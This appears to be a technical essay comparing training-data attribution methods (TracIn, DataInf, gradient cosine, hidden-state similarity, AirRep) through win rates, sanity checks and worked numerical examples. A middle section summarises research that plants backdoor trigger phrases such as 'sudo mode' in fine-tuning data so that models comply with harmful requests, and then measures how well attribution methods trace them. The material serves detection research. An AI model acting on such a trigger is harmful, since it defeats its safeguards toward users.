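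DataInf makes this second kind of correction. As Vitel and Chhabra write it, DataInf divides each layer's score by a quantity proportional to the average squared gradient in that layer. We can therefore use their noise filtering test to roughly check how much the weighting matters.

On Mistral, TracIn averaged over all layers did almost exactly as well as TracIn on the classification head alone. Both had a win rate of 0.27 and an average accuracy of 70.2% over the eight tasks, and their accuracies differed by less than half a point on seven of them. On Llama, the win rates were 0.16 and 0.17. TracIn on Mistral's first eight layers had a win rate of 0.59, so the scores from the other layers did contain useful information. Adding them to the head's scores made no visible difference, most likely because the head's scores were much larger.

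Using every layer hurt DataInf less. On Mistral, its all-layer version had a win rate of 0.53, compared with 0.63 for its best group of layers, and on RoBERTa it tied for first place with other methods.

Weighting the layers equally doesn't solve the problem either. Vitel and Chhabra's formula for the all-layer cosine averages the cosines of the individual layers, so no layer can dominate just because its gradients are large. On Mistral, this average had a win rate of only 0.28, compared with 0.48 for the first eight layers. The head's cosine had a win rate of 0.08, and an equal average gives layers that perform this poorly the same weight as the others.

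### Combining ranks and votes

Vitel and Chhabra propose two ways of combining scores without using their magnitudes. Both combine scores across layers and across validation examples, because the filtering test requires one overall score for each training example.

The first method, called Rank, sorts the training examples separately for each validation example and each layer. In each list, a training example gets one point for every example ranked below it, and its final score is the sum of its points over all the lists. As a result, a layer with huge gradients counts no more than any other.

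The second method, Vote, uses only the bottom of each list. The training example with the lowest score gets $k$ votes, the next lowest gets $k-1$, and so on down to zero. The filter removes the examples with the most votes.

Averaging and voting can give different results. Suppose the training set contains a positive review mislabelled as negative, a negative review mislabelled as positive, and a correctly labelled review. For a positive validation review, their scores are −100, 100 and −5. For a negative validation review, they are 100, −100 and 2. The averages are 0, 0 and −1.5, so a filter based on averages removes the correct review. Voting with $k=1$ gives each mislabelled review one vote and the correct one none. Rank gives all three reviews two points, so it can't separate them.

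Ignoring the size of the scores also has a cost. In the two-layer example, A wins in one layer and B in the other, so Rank makes it a tie, however large the margins are. Now add a third training example, C, with cosines of 0.5 in the first layer and 0.1 in the last. The first layer's order is B, C, A, and the last layer's is A, B, C. B now has three points, A has two and C has one. The tie between A and B is broken by an example that tells us nothing about either of them. (Elections that use the Borda count, which awards points by rank in this way, have the same problem.)

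These win rates on Mistral come from a comparison of all three ways of combining scores. In that comparison, removing examples at random has a win rate of 0.43.

| Score | Layers | Average | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0–7 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| | Head | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| | All | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| DataInf | 0–7 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| | All | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Cosine | 0–7 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
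| | Head | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| | All | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Voting helps TracIn and DataInf a great deal. Last-layer TracIn rises from 12th place to first and all-layer TracIn from 14th to first, tied with nine other combinations that all use voting. Accuracy with all-layer TracIn rises from 70.2% to 78.3%. Random removal gives 73.6% and perfect filtering 81.9%, so without voting all-layer TracIn is worse than random removal, and with voting it achieves more than half of the possible improvement over random removal.

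Voting also makes the choice of layer much less important. Depending on the layers used, the accuracies of TracIn and DataInf range from 69.7% to 75.7% with averaging, but only from 77.1% to 78.8% with voting. For this model and task, the method of combining scores matters more than the choice of layer, which most of the dispute has been about.

However, most of this improvement can't come from combining layers better. Voting raises the head's win rate from 0.27 to 0.75, even though the head is a single layer and voting there combines only validation examples. Voting over all layers (0.81 for TracIn) also does no better than voting over the first eight (0.83). Including every layer seems to be a safe choice for someone who doesn't know which layers work best, but it does no better than using a good group.

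Rank and Vote also leave out validation examples that the model classifies wrongly, whereas the average includes them. This filter explains little of the head's improvement, because Rank also uses it and reaches only 0.32. The improvement must come mainly from the attention to the bottom of each list, as in the example with the three reviews.

### Why voting doesn't suit the cosine

Voting lowered the gradient cosine's win rate for six of the seven choices of layers on Mistral and five of the seven on Llama. One reason is probably that the cosine ranks many mislabeled examples in the middle, where they get no votes, as Vitel and Chhabra found on Mistral.

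Gradient length is another explanation. Mislabelled examples tend to have long gradients. The dot product puts long gradients that point the opposite way at the very bottom of the list, and voting picks out exactly these examples. The cosine ignores length, so the bottom of its list contains any example whose gradient points the opposite way, including ones the model has already learned well. Length therefore helps to find wrong labels, even though it makes a list of similar examples worse.

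The number of votes matters too. On Qwen, TracIn and DataInf detected the most flipped labels with $k$ between 10 and 50, while the cosine did worst at around 50 and improved with larger values. Vitel and Chhabra's main text sets $k$ to the number of examples to remove, which would be up to 1,350, but an appendix gives 30 for all the main experiments. If 30 is correct, the comparison used a value that suits TracIn and DataInf but not the cosine.

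Results on the other models were less impressive. On RoBERTa, voting moved last-layer TracIn from 10th place to second. On Llama, Rank worked better than Vote for all-layer TracIn, raising its accuracy from 68.9% to 74.5%, but this was still below the 76.3% for random removal. Results on the grammar task, CoLA, were weak throughout. Even on Mistral, all-layer TracIn with voting was 76.4% accurate on this task, compared with 77.9% for random removal and 80.1% for voting over the first eight layers.

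The results provide little evidence about explaining a single prediction. With only one test input, the votes could come only from the layers, and the largest gains came from combining validation examples. A list of similar examples also depends on the top of the ranking, whereas this version of voting uses the bottom. Votes could instead go to the highest-scoring examples in each layer, but the filtering test doesn't show whether that would produce better explanations.

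### All-layer scores in large models

For large modern language models, the first obstacle to using every layer is storage. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies TrackStar to models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on 365 million web texts. At four bytes per number, storing a full gradient for each text would take about 12 million terabytes. TrackStar instead stores projected gradients, which are much shorter vectors, and corrects the scores with an approximate Hessian. This lets it compare each query with every candidate text, whereas some earlier methods first had to narrow down the candidates by word overlap.

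Compression solves the storage problem but doesn't determine how much each layer should count. A projection that preserves dot products also preserves the dominance of large layers, so only the Hessian correction or a separate normalization can rebalance them. Compression also doesn't correct for differences in length between examples. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* reports that web texts tend to have larger gradients than single factual sentences because they are longer, and that one of the method's constants has to be larger for web texts. In a plain dot product, a long document could therefore outrank a short one that states the relevant fact.

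How the layers are combined may also have affected some negative results about influence functions. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that DataInf and two other methods did poorly at detecting harmful data, identifying classes and finding planted backdoors. Li and colleagues blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain convergence and a weak link between changes in the weights and changes in behaviour. Vitel and Chhabra point out that the study averaged over all layers, and suggest that choosing better layers and better ways of combining them could improve the results. This is plausible for TracIn-like scores, given how closely the all-layer average followed the head on Mistral. But Vitel and Chhabra didn't repeat those experiments, and their own results suggest that DataInf loses less from averaging.

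Gu and colleagues got better results from a single middle layer than from TracIn or LESS on all layers, so using more layers doesn't always improve a score. But if a few layers with large gradients dominated the all-layer scores, the experiment in effect compared the middle layer with a few badly chosen layers, and a more balanced combination of all layers might have done as well.

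## The case for comparing hidden states instead of gradients

The gradient scores in the previous sections all combine the similarity of a layer's inputs with the agreement between error signals. Without the error signals, the score compares only hidden states. This means running the model forward on each example, saving a vector of hidden states, and finding the training vectors closest to the test input's.

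In a classifier, closeness at the last hidden layer has a definite meaning. The head computes its class scores from that vector alone, so two inputs with the same vector get the same prediction, and two inputs with nearby vectors get similar scores:

$$|w\cdot a-w\cdot a'|\le\|w\|\,\|a-a'\|$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are the two hidden states, and $w$ is the head's weight vector for one class. If the hidden states are 0.1 apart and $w$ has length 2, the scores for that class differ by at most 0.2. The head therefore treats the nearest training example almost exactly like the test input. This is close to what someone asking for a precedent wants, and gradient scores don't guarantee it.

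### One forward pass and one vector

Hidden states can be compared without a label for the test input, whereas a gradient score needs a label or a response to compute the loss, and people usually use the model's own prediction. A prompt's hidden state is available before the model answers. In a classifier, correcting a training example's label also leaves its hidden state unchanged, so the stored vectors remain valid.

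Hidden states also take less computation than gradients. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, estimated that scoring a pool of texts with LESS, which takes gradients at several checkpoints, requires 4.5 times as much computation as using hidden states. They computed hidden states for 4.8 million texts in 87 GPU-hours, but did not have enough compute to run LESS on a pool of 5.8 million. Hidden-state vectors are also short enough for standard nearest-neighbour software to search quickly. For a model with 0.5 billion weights, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, needed 896 numbers per text for hidden states and 18,432 for the most accurate gradient method.

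Most of this saving disappears when hidden states are compared with last-layer gradients in a classifier, because those gradients add only one residual per class to each stored hidden state. The saving is a good reason to avoid gradients from lower layers and gradients in text generators, where every position contributes its own gradient.

### Layer, position and distance

Comparing hidden states still requires choosing a layer. The guarantee above favours the last layer of a classifier. But a text generator's last layer serves to predict the next token, so it may represent two texts on unrelated subjects as similar because the same word is likely to come next. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) compared the layers of language models on 32 text-embedding tasks and found that intermediate layers often represent texts better than the last. These tasks test how useful the vectors are for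 purposes such as classifying texts, so the finding is evidence about similarity, not about which examples influenced a model.

Each layer produces one hidden state per token, so comparing whole texts requires choosing one state or combining several. The hidden-state baseline in *LESS* (2024), the paper that introduced the gradient method, uses the state at the last token. In a text generator, each state depends only on the tokens up to that position, so only the last state covers the whole text. Ivison and colleagues instead use a weighted average of all the states, with more weight on later ones. In a text of $L$ tokens, token $i$ gets weight $i/(1+2+\dots+L)$, so the weights for three tokens are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

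Models trained on data that this variant, called RDS+, selected for seven tasks scored 46.4 on average, against 45.8 for a plain average over positions and 45.4 for the last token alone. The choice of text to encode made more difference. Using only the prompts lowered the average to 43.2, and using only the responses lowered it to 45.1. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller gaps may be noise.

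The third choice is which distance measure to use. In the toy toxicity classifier, the comment with one insult has a hidden value of 1 and the comment with two insults has a hidden value of 2. Their cosine similarity is 1, a perfect match, although the model gives them toxic probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88. Euclidean distance distinguishes them, and the guarantee uses this measure.

Cosine similarity has another problem in language models. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that a few coordinates, often just one to three, dominate both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as BERT and GPT-2. These are often not the coordinates that most affect the model's behaviour.

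Suppose the test input's hidden state is (20, 1, 1), and two training examples have the states A = (4, 1, 1) and B = (20, −1, −1). A matches the test input in two of three coordinates and B in one, but B has the higher cosine, 0.99 against 0.96, because the first coordinate dominates the others. Timkey and van Schijndel correct for this by standardizing, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If the first coordinate has mean 16 and standard deviation 8, and the others have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the cosines become 0.40 for A and −0.78 for B.

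Standardizing is an easy fix for this problem, though it also gives more weight to small coordinates that are mostly noise. Ivison and colleagues computed cosine similarity from the weighted averages without standardizing and still got good results.

### Harmful texts, classes and backdoors

The results that most strongly favour hidden states come from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and compared RepSim, a hidden-state score, with the gradient dot product, DataInf and LiSSA, an older approximation to influence functions. RepSim uses the last layer's state at the last token, according to *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026).

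In the first test, Li and colleagues mixed 20 harmful prompts and responses with benign ones and looked for the harmful examples that led to a harmful answer. In the second, they looked for training examples of the same class as the test example. They used three datasets of 1,000 examples each, whose classes were five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence (Grammars) and ten kinds of arithmetic problem (MathQA). In the third, they planted backdoors, which are phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model comply with harmful requests when they appear at the end of an instruction. They then looked for training examples with the same phrase as the test example.

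Accuracy in the table is the percentage of test examples whose top-ranked training example belongs to the right group. Coverage is the percentage of the top-ranked training examples that belong to that group, counting as many examples as the group has members (the top 20 for a group of 20). LiSSA's accuracy was within a percentage point of the dot product's in all these rows.

| Test | Model | Dot product, accuracy | DataInf, accuracy | Hidden states, accuracy | Hidden states, coverage |
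|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts, 20 among 250 | Llama-2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 97.7 | 51.3 |
| | Mistral | 21.2 | 10.0 | 96.0 | 16.1 |
| Emotion | Llama-2 | 26.7 | 33.2 | 88.5 | 48.0 |
| | Mistral | 43.8 | 35.5 | 92.2 | 72.9 |
| Grammars | Llama-2 | 14.0 | 39.0 | 100 | 98.3 |
| | Mistral | 54.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| MathQA | Llama-2 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Mistral | 94.0 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 |
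| Five backdoor phrases | Llama-2 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 | 91.3 |
| | Mistral | 20.0 | 16.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 |

Hidden states have the highest accuracy in every row, but their coverage is less impressive. On Mistral, the top-ranked example is harmful 96% of the time, yet on average only about three of the top 20 are harmful, compared with between one and two in a random list.

The harmful examples did cause the behaviour, at least as a group. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on benign texts alone left the rate of harmful answers at 0.48%, while fine-tuning on the mixed data raised it to 90.48%. For the class datasets, Li and colleagues also retrained the models on the top-ranked examples, pooled over all the validation examples. On Emotion and Grammars, the hidden-state selections gave more accurate models than the gradient selections, and on MathQA all the selections did about as well as the full training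 set. This evidence is useful, but it comes from pooled sets rather than from the list for each input. If a gradient score returns the same few examples for many inputs, pooling them yields a small and unvaried training set, even if each list is good on its own.

Any measure of text similarity may also do well on these tests, because a backdoor phrase is a fixed string and an instruction to transform a sentence presumably includes the name of the transformation. Li and colleagues included no word-matching or text-embedding baseline, so we can't tell how much the model's own hidden states contributed.

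A similar test by Sun and colleagues did include a separate text encoder, GTE-Small, which has 30 million weights and no access to the model under study. Its top-ranked example had the same safety label as the test example 90.6% of the time, compared with 83.2% for LoGra, an influence-function method. So an encoder can recognize harmful texts without information about the model that learned from them. On a collection of 66 language tasks, however, GTE-Small found an example of the same task only 50.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for LoGra.

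LoGra's results also suggest that Li and colleagues tested gradients in a weak form. A score unrelated to harmfulness would rank a harmful example first about 8% of the time, because 20 of the 250 examples are harmful. The dot product on Llama-2 did so 0.1% of the time, so something systematically pushed benign examples to the top. Gradient length is a likely cause, because none of the three formulas divides by it, whereas LoGra scales every corrected gradient to length 1. The two studies use different models and data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

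Li and colleagues' deepest objection to gradients is that changes in the weights need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on benign texts moved its weights as far as fine-tuning it on harmful texts, by 0.13, but only the harmful texts made the model unsafe. However, these distances don't show the direction of the changes. Li and colleagues also report that the two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart, which means the two changes were almost at right angles. A gradient dot product is sensitive to this kind of difference.

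### Selecting instruction data

Instruction tuning trains a model on prompts paired with responses. People often have millions of these pairs but only a handful of examples of the task they care about, and want the pairs that would help most. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 pairs from 200,000 for each of seven tasks and trained Llama-2 7B on them. For each task, they went through its examples in turn, each time adding the remaining pair with the highest score for that example.

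| Task | Random, balanced by source | LESS | Hidden states (RDS+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 45.4 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 16.6 | 21.5 | 20.9 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 40.7 | 41.8 | 42.7 |
| TyDiQA (multilingual questions) | 50.7 | 57.5 | 52.3 |
| Codex (programming) | 27.9 | 19.6 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 80.6 | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 33.2 | 37.9 | 42.3 |
| Average | 42.2 | 44.2 | 46.4 |

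Hidden states score 2.2 points higher than LESS on average, but most of that lead comes from the programming task. That task has only 148 test problems, and LESS did worse on it than random selection. Without it, the lead shrinks to about half a point. The results for LESS and for hidden states each come from one training run. The stronger argument for hidden states is that they scale, since their average rose to 50.5 with the full pool of 5.8 million pairs.

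Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, repeated the comparison with the same model, a subsample of the same pool and the same selection rule, using cosine similarity for both gradients and hidden states. They divided the pool into ten bands by distance from the task's examples, trained a model on 500 pairs from each band and measured its loss on those examples. With LESS, the loss rose steadily with distance. With hidden states, distance hardly predicted the loss, and on BBH the farthest band gave the lowest loss.

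Nayak and colleagues then selected between 500 and 10,000 pairs and trained three models for each setting. LESS gave the lowest loss on all five tasks, while hidden states sometimes did worse than random selection. LESS also gave the best answers on BBH, TyDiQA and MMLU-Pro, but hidden states gave the best answers on GSM8K. When they switched to another pool, hidden states matched or beat LESS on answers, although distance under LESS still predicted the loss well.

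Ivison and colleagues found a large advantage for LESS on TyDiQA, and so did Nayak and colleagues. The two studies disagree about GSM8K and BBH, where the differences Ivison and colleagues found were less than a point. So the evidence doesn't clearly favour either hidden states or gradients for training a good model. The loss is the more relevant measure for explaining a prediction, because it tracks the probability of a given output, and gradients have a clear advantage on that measure.

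### Predicting the effect of retraining

Sun and colleagues tested influence more directly. They drew 100 random subsets of a training set, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5 0.5B on each, and recorded each copy's loss on every test example. A method predicts these losses by adding up its scores for the examples in each subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, averaged over the test examples. The table shows this score multiplied by 100 and averaged over four datasets.

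| Method | Numbers stored per text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer hidden states | 896 | 3.9 |
| GTE-Small text embedding | 384 | 7.7 |
| TF-IDF word overlap | – | 10.0 |
| TracIn, gradients scaled to length 1 | 18,432 | 11.3 |
| LESS | about 8,200 | 16.2 |
| LoGra | 18,432 | 18.5 |
| AirRep | 384 | 26.2 |

Comparing hidden states does worse than counting shared words. About three-quarters of its score comes from the dataset with safety labels, where it scores 11.9. It scores below 2 on the other three, which is almost no correlation. Even LoGra's predictions are weak in absolute terms, so the table doesn't strongly support gradients either.

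Sun and colleagues may have tested an unfavourable version of the hidden-state method, since they used the last layer of a small model. The work of Skean and colleagues suggests that an intermediate layer might do better. But it would have to do much better to match gradients, and nobody has shown that a layer that represents texts well also predicts the effect of training on them.

A more basic reason for doubt is that similarities between hidden states seem to reflect general knowledge about texts that many models share, which makes it hard to use them to explain what one particular model learned. Ivison and colleagues took their hidden states from the model before fine-tuning, and found that hidden states from a different model worked equally well. They selected data with eight models and trained each of the eight on every selection. The average result for each selecting model ranged only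 from 60.5 to 63.0, and selecting with the same model that they then trained brought no consistent advantage. A small model can therefore choose training data for a large one.

### Learning a representation from retrained models

AirRep, the method at the bottom of the table, keeps the short vectors but learns them from the effects of training. Sun and colleagues started with GTE-Small and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B on 10,000 random subsets of 1,000 examples, recording the losses on held-out examples. They then trained the encoder to predict which of two subsets had helped a given example more. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are its scores for the better and the worse subset, the encoder's loss for the pair is

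$$-w\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(f_1-f_2)}}$$

where the weight $w$ is larger when the subsets' actual effects differed more, and zero when they barely differed. With $w=1$, a correct lead of 1 costs 0.31 and a lead of 1 for the wrong subset costs 1.31.

When AirRep scores a group of examples, it also gives more weight to those most relevant to the test input. This weighting accounts for much of its lead. Without it, AirRep scored 19.8, only slightly more than LoGra's 18.5. Listing similar examples for one prediction doesn't require group scores, so 19.8 may be the fairer number. Even at that score, AirRep matches LoGra with vectors one forty-eighth as long.

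Training the encoder takes a lot of compute, but it then encodes text almost a hundred times faster than LoGra. Sun and colleagues calculate that an AirRep encoder trained from scratch to match a smaller version of LoGra makes up for the compute used to train it after encoding about 475,000 texts.

AirRep predicts influence better than raw hidden states do, but it loses their main advantage because its vectors come from a separate encoder and don't show which examples the model itself represents as similar. Sun and colleagues used the encoder trained on the 0.5-billion-weight model for models of up to 7 billion weights, with good results. But AirRep then gives the same list of training examples for each of these models, even if they learned different things from the same examples.

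### The missing label

A gradient score can mark a mislabelled neighbour as an opponent, but a hidden-state score can't, because a classifier's hidden states don't depend on the training label.

It is easy to account for labels in a two-class classifier. Reversing the sign of the hidden-state cosine when the training label disagrees with the prediction gives the last layer's gradient cosine, so at this layer the two approaches differ only by a label check. Changing the score may be unnecessary, because printing the label beside each neighbour lets the reader notice a toxic comment labelled non-toxic at the top of the list, whereas a list of proponents would leave it out.

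Text generators are different because the label is text. Ivison and colleagues run the prompt and response through the model together, so the response affects the vector, and their results with responses alone show that the response carries useful information. A wrong response gives a different vector from a right one, but not necessarily an opposite one, so the score still can't distinguish an example that worked against the prediction from one that is unrelated.

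### Combining hidden states with gradients

Hidden states take less compute than gradients, but the evidence suggests they can't substitute for them, because the two rank training examples differently. Schoenegger and Roth report that in 2021 Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the two rankings on BERT models. Schoenegger and Roth's own correlations, from a comparison of 12 methods on seven newer text generators, are considerably lower. They also tested whether one method's scores can predict which of two training texts another method ranks higher. Between gradients and hidden states, these predictions were at most 65% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

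Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods capture different aspects of influence and suggest combining them. But they deliberately did not test how well any method performs. Their results show only that the rankings differ, which could be because one of them is worse.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) proposes such a combination, called RepT. For each example, it joins the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to the error signal at the first token of the response. If one compares two joined vectors by their dot product, the result is

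$$a\cdot a'+d\cdot d'$$

A gradient score multiplies the similarity of the hidden states by the similarity of the error signals. If a score adds them instead, a training example can score highly for its hidden state alone, even if the error signals have nothing in common.

In the first section's numerical example, the inputs had a dot product of 4, and the error signals had a dot product of 0.4 when the labels matched and −0.6 when they were opposite. Joining the two parts adds their dot products, giving 4.4 and 3.4, so the comment with the opposite label still looks like a close match. The gradient scores were 1.6 and −2.4. Scaling each part to length 1 before joining them changes the sums to 1.8 and −0.2, which restores the difference in sign. A combined score therefore depends on the balance between its parts, much as an all-layer score depends on the layer weights.

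## What the same-class and randomization checks can show

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine largely because it did best among the relevance scores they compared on three checks, none of which involves retraining. They call these checks minimal requirements and consider a score that fails any of them unfit for explaining predictions by similar examples. How strongly the results support the recommendation depends on what a score must do to pass.

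### Three minimal requirements

The model randomization test ranks the training examples twice for the same test input, once with the trained model and once with a randomly initialized one. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A good score should give a correlation near zero, because a list that an untrained model also produces can't explain what the trained model learned. The test concerns faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation reflect how the model arrived at its prediction.

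The identical class test checks whether an explanation is plausible to the user, by checking whether the top-ranked training example has the class that the model predicted for the test input. Someone who reads that an image is a cat because a similar image was a dog will think something is broken. Hanawa and colleagues expect users to blame the model for a nonsensical explanation even when the prediction is right, and they cite a 2015 finding that people tend to ignore an algorithm after seeing it make errors.

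The identical subclass test applies the same requirement to a finer class that the training labels hide. Suppose a model only distinguishes animals from vehicles, and the explanation for a cat is a picture of a frog. Both are animals, so the class is right. Some users may accept the frog because both animals have eyes, but others won't see the connection. An example from the same subclass, in this case another cat, should convince both groups.

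Hanawa and colleagues created hidden subclasses by randomly dividing each dataset's classes into two groups and training a model to tell the groups apart. They then checked whether the top-ranked example's original class matched the test example's. Because the division is random, no particular taxonomy favours one score over another. They used only test examples that the model classified correctly, because an example from the wrong group can't have the right subclass.

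### How the scores did

The experiments covered two image datasets (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (questions from TREC and headlines from AG News) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each dataset, plus a second network on CIFAR-10, for 13 models in total. For each check, they sampled 500 test inputs and scored all the training examples against them. They repeated the whole procedure, including training, ten times. The models were small even for 2020, with between 1,000 and 27,000 weights in six of the seven networks and 2.2 million in the largest.

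| Score | Randomization test | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Last hidden state, cosine | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| All hidden states, cosine | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Raw inputs, cosine | failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |

The numbers are average success rates. The dot product and influence functions do badly because a few training examples with very large gradients repeatedly rank highest.

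The average for the gradient cosine covers all 13 models, but the averages for hidden states cover only the seven networks, because a logistic regression has no hidden layer. On those seven networks, the gradient cosine finds the right subclass 72% of the time and the cosine of all hidden states 74%, so the gradient cosine no longer leads on the subclass test. It still leads on the class test, at 99% against 87%.

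In tests on the same seven networks, comparing raw inputs without any model finds the right subclass 64% of the time, about as often as comparing last hidden states.

In one AG News example, the model correctly assigns a headline about John Kerry widening his lead in California to "world". The gradient cosine returns a headline about a poll that has George Bush two points ahead of Kerry. The last hidden state returns one about a hurricane approaching Florida, labelled "science and technology", and influence functions return one about the death of a Greek judo fighter, labelled "sports". The poll is clearly the best explanation, but the cosine of the raw inputs also returns it, so it can be found without using anything the model learned.

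### Why the gradient cosine passes the class test

For a linear classifier with residual $r$ and input $x$, the reason follows from the product identity:

$$\cos(g,g')=\cos(r,r')\,\cos(x,x')$$

The labels affect the similarity through the residuals. Suppose there are three classes and the model predicts the first for a test input, with a residual of (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training example of the first class has the residual (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1). The dot product of the two residuals is 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.12, their lengths are 0.245 and 0.510, and their cosine is 0.96. A training example of the second class has the residual (0.3, −0.5, 0.2). The dot product of this residual with the test residual is −0.06 − 0.05 + 0.02 = −0.09, and the cosine is −0.60.

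Differences in input similarity can rarely reverse this. If the same-class example has an input cosine of only 0.3 and the other example has 0.9, their gradient cosines are 0.29 and −0.54, so the same-class example still ranks higher.

Hanawa and colleagues point out that the residual cosine is never negative when the labels agree, but can be when they differ. This result can be sharpened by dividing each residual by the size of its negative entry, so that the labelled class has −1 and the other entries add up to 1. The residual's length is then between 1 and √2. If two examples share a label, the two −1s contribute 1 to the dot product and nothing subtracts from it, so the cosine is at least 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. If the labels differ, only the classes that are wrong for both examples can contribute positively, and the cosine is at most 0.5.

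Apart from ties, a score that ignores the inputs and compares only residuals will always pick a training example of the predicted class. It therefore passes the identical class test perfectly for any softmax classifier, no matter how bad the classifier's features are.

On CIFAR-10, a logistic regression on raw pixels had a test accuracy of only 35%, but the gradient cosine passed the class test for nearly all test images. Even the ten highest-ranked training images nearly always had the predicted class. The cosine of the pixels alone passed 26% of the time.

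The test is right to check the predicted class, because an explanation should account for the prediction the model made, even a wrong one. But the gradient cosine uses both the predicted class and the training labels. Hidden-state scores reach 89% at the last layer without using either, which is arguably the more impressive result. Restricting the hidden-state ranking to training examples with the predicted label would raise this to 100%.

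Deep networks have more layers than this derivation covers, but Hanawa and colleagues found that the residuals are essential there too. For each CIFAR-10 test image, they drew one training image of the same class and one of a different class, and compared the gradient cosines with the residual cosines.

### With two classes the label is only a sign

With two classes, the residual cosine is 1 if the two examples share a label and −1 if they don't. The last layer's gradient cosine is the hidden-state cosine multiplied by this value, which makes the class test even easier to pass.

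In many networks, the activations of the last hidden layer can't be negative. The cosine between two of these hidden states is then never negative, so every training example with the predicted label scores zero or more, and every other example scores zero or less. The last-layer score therefore can't fail the same-class test unless there is a tie at zero. This would be true even of a toxicity classifier whose lower layers had never been trained. Passing the test shows that the score depends on the labels, which we already knew from the formula, but it shows almost nothing about the features.

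The argument also applies to lower layers. If $t$ is the probability the model gave to the wrong class, the gradient of the loss with respect to any set of weights is $t$ or $-t$ times the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The cosine removes $t$ and keeps the sign. The similarity that the sign multiplies differs from layer to layer and can be negative in lower layers, so a pass isn't guaranteed. Still, the class test mostly checks the sign, which all the layers share, so it is a poor way to choose between them.

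### What the subclass test adds

The subclass test is more useful here because knowing the label isn't enough to pass it. The model trains on two groups, so all the training examples in the predicted group have a residual cosine of exactly 1 with the test input. The residual cosine is the same for a cat and a frog if both are in group A, which is why it did about as well as chance on this test when used alone. Any success beyond picking the right group comes from the other factor, feature similarity.

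The label still helps by excluding half of the wrong answers. The logistic regressions show how much it helps, because their gradient cosine is the cosine of the raw inputs, with the sign flipped when the two labels differ. The only other difference is the bias, which adds a constant entry to each input. The table gives the share of test examples whose top-ranked training example has the right subclass.

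| Data | Raw inputs, cosine | Gradient cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| TREC questions | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| AG News | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Vehicle | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Segment | 0.93 | 0.96 |

On average, the success rate rises from 0.70 to 0.79 without any learned features. The gap on the seven networks is about the same size, with 0.72 for the gradient cosine and 0.63 for the last hidden state. Some of that gap may therefore also come from the label. Only a comparison with the last layer's gradient cosine could settle this, and that comparison is missing.

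The results for one network, MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, nevertheless suggest that the lower layers contribute something. The last hidden state finds the right subclass for 32% of test images, the full gradient cosine for 54%, and all hidden states together for 71%. A label check probably wouldn't help the last hidden state much, because when the same kind of network was trained on the ten original classes, its nearest neighbours had the right class practically every time. The last hidden state seems to have kept the distinction the network needed and lost much of the other information, as in the toy classifier that merged insults and threats.

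*Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA*, a 2024 paper that uses both tests, gives the expected success rate of a random score as one divided by the number of original classes, or 10% for CIFAR-10 and 25% for AG News. A stricter baseline is a score that always finds the right group but guesses the class within it. If the groups are equally large, this score succeeds 20% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 50% on AG News. The gradient cosine's 65% for the AG News network looks modest against that baseline.

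The results are worse when more examples are checked. Hanawa and colleagues also tested whether all ten of the highest-ranked examples were of the right kind, reasoning that several consistent examples make a prediction more credible. For the AG News network, the gradient cosine's top ten all had the right class almost every time, but all had the right subclass only 4% of the time. For MobileNetV2, the figures were 92% and 6%. A user who looks past the first example will therefore usually see some from the wrong subclass.

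### When the model ignores the subclasses

A low score on the subclass test can result from the model rather than the explanation method. If a network separates animals from vehicles by detecting sky and grass, it may not distinguish a cat on a lawn from a frog on a lawn. A faithful explanation for the cat would then show the frog and fail the test. Comparing raw inputs might turn up another cat and pass, and the user would wrongly conclude that the model recognizes cats.

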